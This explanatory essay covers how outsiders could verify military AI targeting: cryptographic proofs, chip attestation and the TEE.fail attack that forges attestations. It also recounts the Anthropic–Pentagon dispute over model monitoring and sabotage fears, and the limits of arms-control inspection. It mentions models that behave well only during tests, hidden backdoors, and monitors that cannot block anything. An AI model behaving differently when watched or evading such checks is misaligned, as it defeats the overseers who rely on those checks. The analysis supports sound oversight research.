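A common illustration of a zero-knowledge proof uses a red ball, a green ball and a colour-blind friend who doubts that they differ. The friend holds one in each hand, puts them behind her back, swaps them or not, and shows them again. You tell her whether she swapped them, and the two of you repeat the test 20 times. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of being right every time would be about one in a million. She ends up convinced that the balls differ but still doesn't know which is red.

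Computer scientists can do something similar for a calculation. The owner of the data turns the calculation into a long set of equations and answers random challenges about them. An owner who had not done the calculation correctly would almost certainly fail.

A force could use a cryptographic proof to show that a particular model flagged a launcher in a particular image, and that both match hashes it lodged earlier. It could also prove that every target in the day's log carried an officer's digital signature before its release. The signature would show that somebody used the officer's key, but not that the officer read the file.

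A simpler proof, which might be more valuable, would show that none of a force's secret aim points fell on a building in a public list of schools. This requires mostly list lookups, so it should take far less computation than proving what a large model computed. If the Minab school had been on such a list, Central Command could not have produced the proof for 28 February 2026, and somebody would have had to find out why. A dishonest force could produce the proof using a dummy list of harmless aim points, so outsiders would later have to ask it to open the entries for places it had visibly bombed.

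The main drawback of cryptographic proofs is computing time, because proving a model's run takes far more computation than the run itself. In 2024 the developers of zkLLM reported that it could prove one run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Army leaders have hoped for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. If each decision involved one run of such a model, proving an hour's decisions could take one machine up to 250 hours. Proving a random sample of 60 would take at most 15 hours. Newer methods are probably faster, and a model that only looks for vehicles may be much smaller.

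Researchers have tested these proofs on real AI models, but no armed force has announced using one for targeting. The main advantage of the proofs is that outsiders would have to trust only the mathematics and the program that writes the equations, not the force's officers or hardware.

### Attestation by the chip

Hardware attestation needs much less computing but more trust. The manufacturer builds a secret key into a chip. When a program starts, the chip hashes the program and signs the hash with that key. The program then runs in a "trusted execution environment", a closed-off area that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature and learn which program ran.

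Nvidia already sells AI chips with this feature. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests using it to confirm that the model an owner deploys is the one evaluators tested. The paper warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

The party that might cheat owns the computer and can take it apart in private. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, an attack that uses a device costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic to a server's memory. They extracted signing keys from current processors. An attacker could use such keys to forge attestations.

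In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) drew on 18 expert interviews to compare chip features with other ways of checking AI data centres, including devices that tap the cables between chips, power meters, and protection for whistleblowers. They conclude that a state could probably get around the technical methods until much more research is done. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start with little preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

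*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a special processor to each AI chip and enclosing both in a tamper-proof case. Rival blocs could each build one of two processors whose outputs have to match, so neither would have to trust the other's. This might, for example, double the overhead from 5 to 10 per cent. Inspectors would also take apart randomly selected finished devices. If they examined one in 1,000, they would have a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch that contained 1,000 compromised devices.

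All three papers are mainly about advanced AI that runs on large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors can count. Software that finds trucks in satellite images may run on a single computer. A force could attest one copy and secretly use another. This method therefore also needs a separate check for what the force left out.

| Method | Status | Whom or what outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|
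| Lodged commitments | In use for website certificates; only proposed for targeting records | Whoever makes the record before it is hashed |
| Glass boxes | Proposed | The boxes, and inspectors' access to them |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | Tested on AI models | The mathematics and the proving software |
| Attestation by existing chips | In commercial use | The manufacturer, and the chip's resistance to its owner |
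| Special processors in sealed cases | Proposed | An international design and production process |

### Valid proofs and wrong inputs

These methods can establish what a computer did with its inputs. They can never establish that the inputs matched the world.

Even if Central Command had kept a perfect log before the Minab strike, with every record sealed and every program attested, the log would not have shown that the building was a school. Its proofs would all have been valid, but they would have shown only that Maven received an entry for a Revolutionary Guard facility, that approved software processed it and that named officers accepted it.

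A camera can sign its own images, which extends the guarantee back to the moment the picture was taken. But the signature can't show whether an object in the picture is a decoy, or whether an analyst correctly identified a building as a barracks.

A commitment does fix a force's predictions at a particular date, so the force can't secretly improve them once the truth comes out. If India's army today released a sample of its old predictions of Pakistani gun positions, outsiders couldn't rule out later corrections unless the army had lodged a hash of the predictions in May 2025.

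### What Anthropic and OpenAI could see

AI companies often monitor how customers use their models, but they may see little of what an armed force does with them on a classified network. This became clear in 2026 during a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models.

The Pentagon had used special "Claude Gov" models since March 2025. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded access to Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic refused to drop those two restrictions. On 27 February 2026, the day before the war with Iran began, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued in two courts.

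Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in April, states that the company has no access to its models once the Pentagon has deployed them. According to the brief, Anthropic can't operate or read any monitoring software in those deployments, has no "direct visibility" into how the military uses Claude, and can't enforce its terms by technical means. This is consistent with its chief executive's remark that he did not know whether Claude had played a part in the Minab strike.

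The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) adds details that the government did not dispute. Anthropic can't see the military's prompts. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. A deployed model does not change unless the Pentagon replaces it with a new one, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test first.

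The Pentagon based its case on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. He warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations", and that the Pentagon would depend on a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also accused Anthropic of seeking a veto over operations, which the company denied.

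By August the government had backed away from the claim that Anthropic could access deployed models. It conceded that Claude was in itself no riskier than other black-box models, but argued that it could not trust Anthropic. On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims.

A federal appeals court in Washington, reviewing a separate designation under another law, ruled two to one for the Pentagon on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic "might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing authorised tasks, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority did not think a bad motive was necessary. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had said she saw no evidence of "maliciousness", according to Bloomberg Government's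 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic asked for a rehearing in October, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

The rulings differ on the law, but both are compatible with the same technical facts. Anthropic shapes the model before delivery but does not see how it is used afterwards, so it cannot act as a monitor.

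OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (28 February 2026) describes a very different arrangement. OpenAI's models would stay in the cloud, where the company would run and update its own classifiers. Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would be "in the loop". OpenAI wrote that this would let it "independently verify" that nobody crossed its three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions.

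Anthropic's account is stronger evidence than OpenAI's. Anthropic made its statements in litigation, where the government had strong reason to contradict them and largely did not. OpenAI's post announces plans that no outsider has tested. Each account also served its company's interests. Anthropic benefited from stressing how little it could see or control, because it was accused of being able to sabotage the military. OpenAI was defending a contentious contract, so it had reason to emphasize how much it could see and control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo, but he was writing about a competitor.

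### What a supplier could catch

A usage classifier is a separate program that reads prompts and answers and estimates whether they fall into a forbidden category. Reviewing its alarms may not require many people. If users sent a million harmless prompts a month and the classifier wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of them, staff with security clearances would have 1,000 false alarms to read. At five minutes each, that would take about 83 hours a month.

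The classifiers would check for breaches of OpenAI's red lines, but asking a model to summarise the reports on a building and rank it as a target need not cross any of them, as long as a person makes the decision. The ban on directing autonomous weapons applies only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Even perfect monitoring of these rules would not have caught the error at Minab, because a request based on an outdated file looks much like a request based on a current one.

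Cleared staff could understand more of the context than a classifier, but they could not tell the public about it, and perhaps not even their own managers. OpenAI says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, but outsiders might then learn only that the contract had ended.

A supplier also has strong reasons not to examine closely how the military uses its system. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million. One of Michael's complaints was that an Anthropic executive, talking to another contractor, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The court record does not show what the concern was, or that Anthropic tried to stop anything, and Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object. Other suppliers may conclude that it is safer not to ask how their systems are used. When something goes wrong, a supplier has an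 interest in blaming the customer's data, as Palantir did after Minab, whether or not the data was at fault.

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, worry that if only the supplier can see why a model refused or changed an answer, commanders can't reconstruct what happened. They want the state to own the logs, including the prompts, the model version and each human intervention. This makes sense for an armed force that must be able to change suppliers, but it leaves the force in control of the evidence about itself.

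A cloud supplier and the force could check each other's records by each hashing every prompt and lodging a daily code derived from the hashes with an audit office. If the codes differed, one party would have lost, added or changed a record. This would require no new technology, and if the supplier's part of the system hashed the prompts automatically, the supplier couldn't read anything it can't read already.

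It would be even easier to start with the risk scores that Claude Gov has recorded. If the Pentagon or its contractors kept them, a cleared auditor could ask how many prompts scored high during the war with Iran and whether anyone reviewed them.

### Neutrons and software

Arms control inspectors have long checked secret equipment without learning how it works. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which had an identical first stage. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* recounts how inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons the missiles gave off, without needing the warhead's design.

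According to Help Net Security, AI has no comparable signal. A model's code and weights (the numbers it learned in training) don't show from the outside whether it would escalate a conflict or disobey an order. A model may also behave well only during tests. A hash can confirm that a model has not changed since its tests, but not that the tests would have exposed such behaviour. Altmann notes that the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had also called arms control for AI-enabled weapons "currently technically unverifiable".

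One approach is to look for physical traces of use. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, points out that a weapon may have acted without human control if it reacted faster than any person could, or if it was part of a swarm too large for human operators to steer. Investigators can also examine crashed drones. A drone that cannot receive commands almost certainly acted alone, and one without a specialised AI chip probably did not. Kallenborn admits that military drones may destroy or encrypt the evidence, and that a large swarm may be following programmed routes.

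Outsiders could also inspect the hardware. CSET's *AI Verification* suggests checking which parts of a weapon contain AI chips and what those chips control. Inspectors could then hash the approved code and attach a device that monitors the system's electromagnetic emissions for changes. Help Net Security suggests measuring how much computing power each country's military AI uses.

These replies are fairly persuasive for autonomous weapons but help much less with decision-support systems. A missile looks the same in flight whether software or an analyst proposed its target. Finding an AI chip in a headquarters would reveal little, because everyone would already expect one there. Measuring computing power might reveal a large language model, but probably not a small image detector.

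For an operational picture, the most useful physical signal is whether the launcher was where the track placed it. A satellite can often show whether a launcher was at a given location, but outsiders don't know the location recorded in the track.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian nuclear arsenals, handled a similar obstacle by requiring a declaration before each check. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, they were told how many warheads each missile carried, and then they chose one missile to check. Covers hid the warheads' design but let inspectors count them. A lodged cryptographic commitment could replace the declaration, and a few tracks could later be opened and compared with satellite images. This check would work only where someone had photographed the launcher at the right time, because a launcher, unlike a missile in a silo, may be gone in 20 minutes.

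### Talks without inspectors

Even for ordinary weapons, states often agree on rules without agreeing on checks. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 per cent had no oversight. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. The INF Treaty collapsed in 2019, and New START expired in February 2026 without a successor.

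UN talks on autonomous weapons have not reversed this trend. States have discussed the subject since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus. Altmann counted more than 100 states in favour of a binding agreement in 2024 and 10 against. By then, the talks had produced only voluntary guidelines, from 2019. As of September 2026, Wan and colleagues still described major powers as resisting binding rules, and the talks had adopted no verification requirements.

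Wan and colleagues recommend that willing states negotiate elsewhere, as they did over cluster munitions from 2007. Those negotiations had a deadline, allowed votes and included campaign groups. They led to a convention signed by 111 states, but not by the United States, Russia or China.

The cluster munitions treaty relies mainly on states' own reports. Gubrud and Altmann say that the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, a project run by non-governmental organisations, does much of the checking in practice. Researchers can find and photograph an unexploded bomblet, but an unsound target recommendation leaves no evidence as distinctive. A treaty on autonomous weapons also might not cover such recommendations, because in a system like Maven a person formally approves each target.
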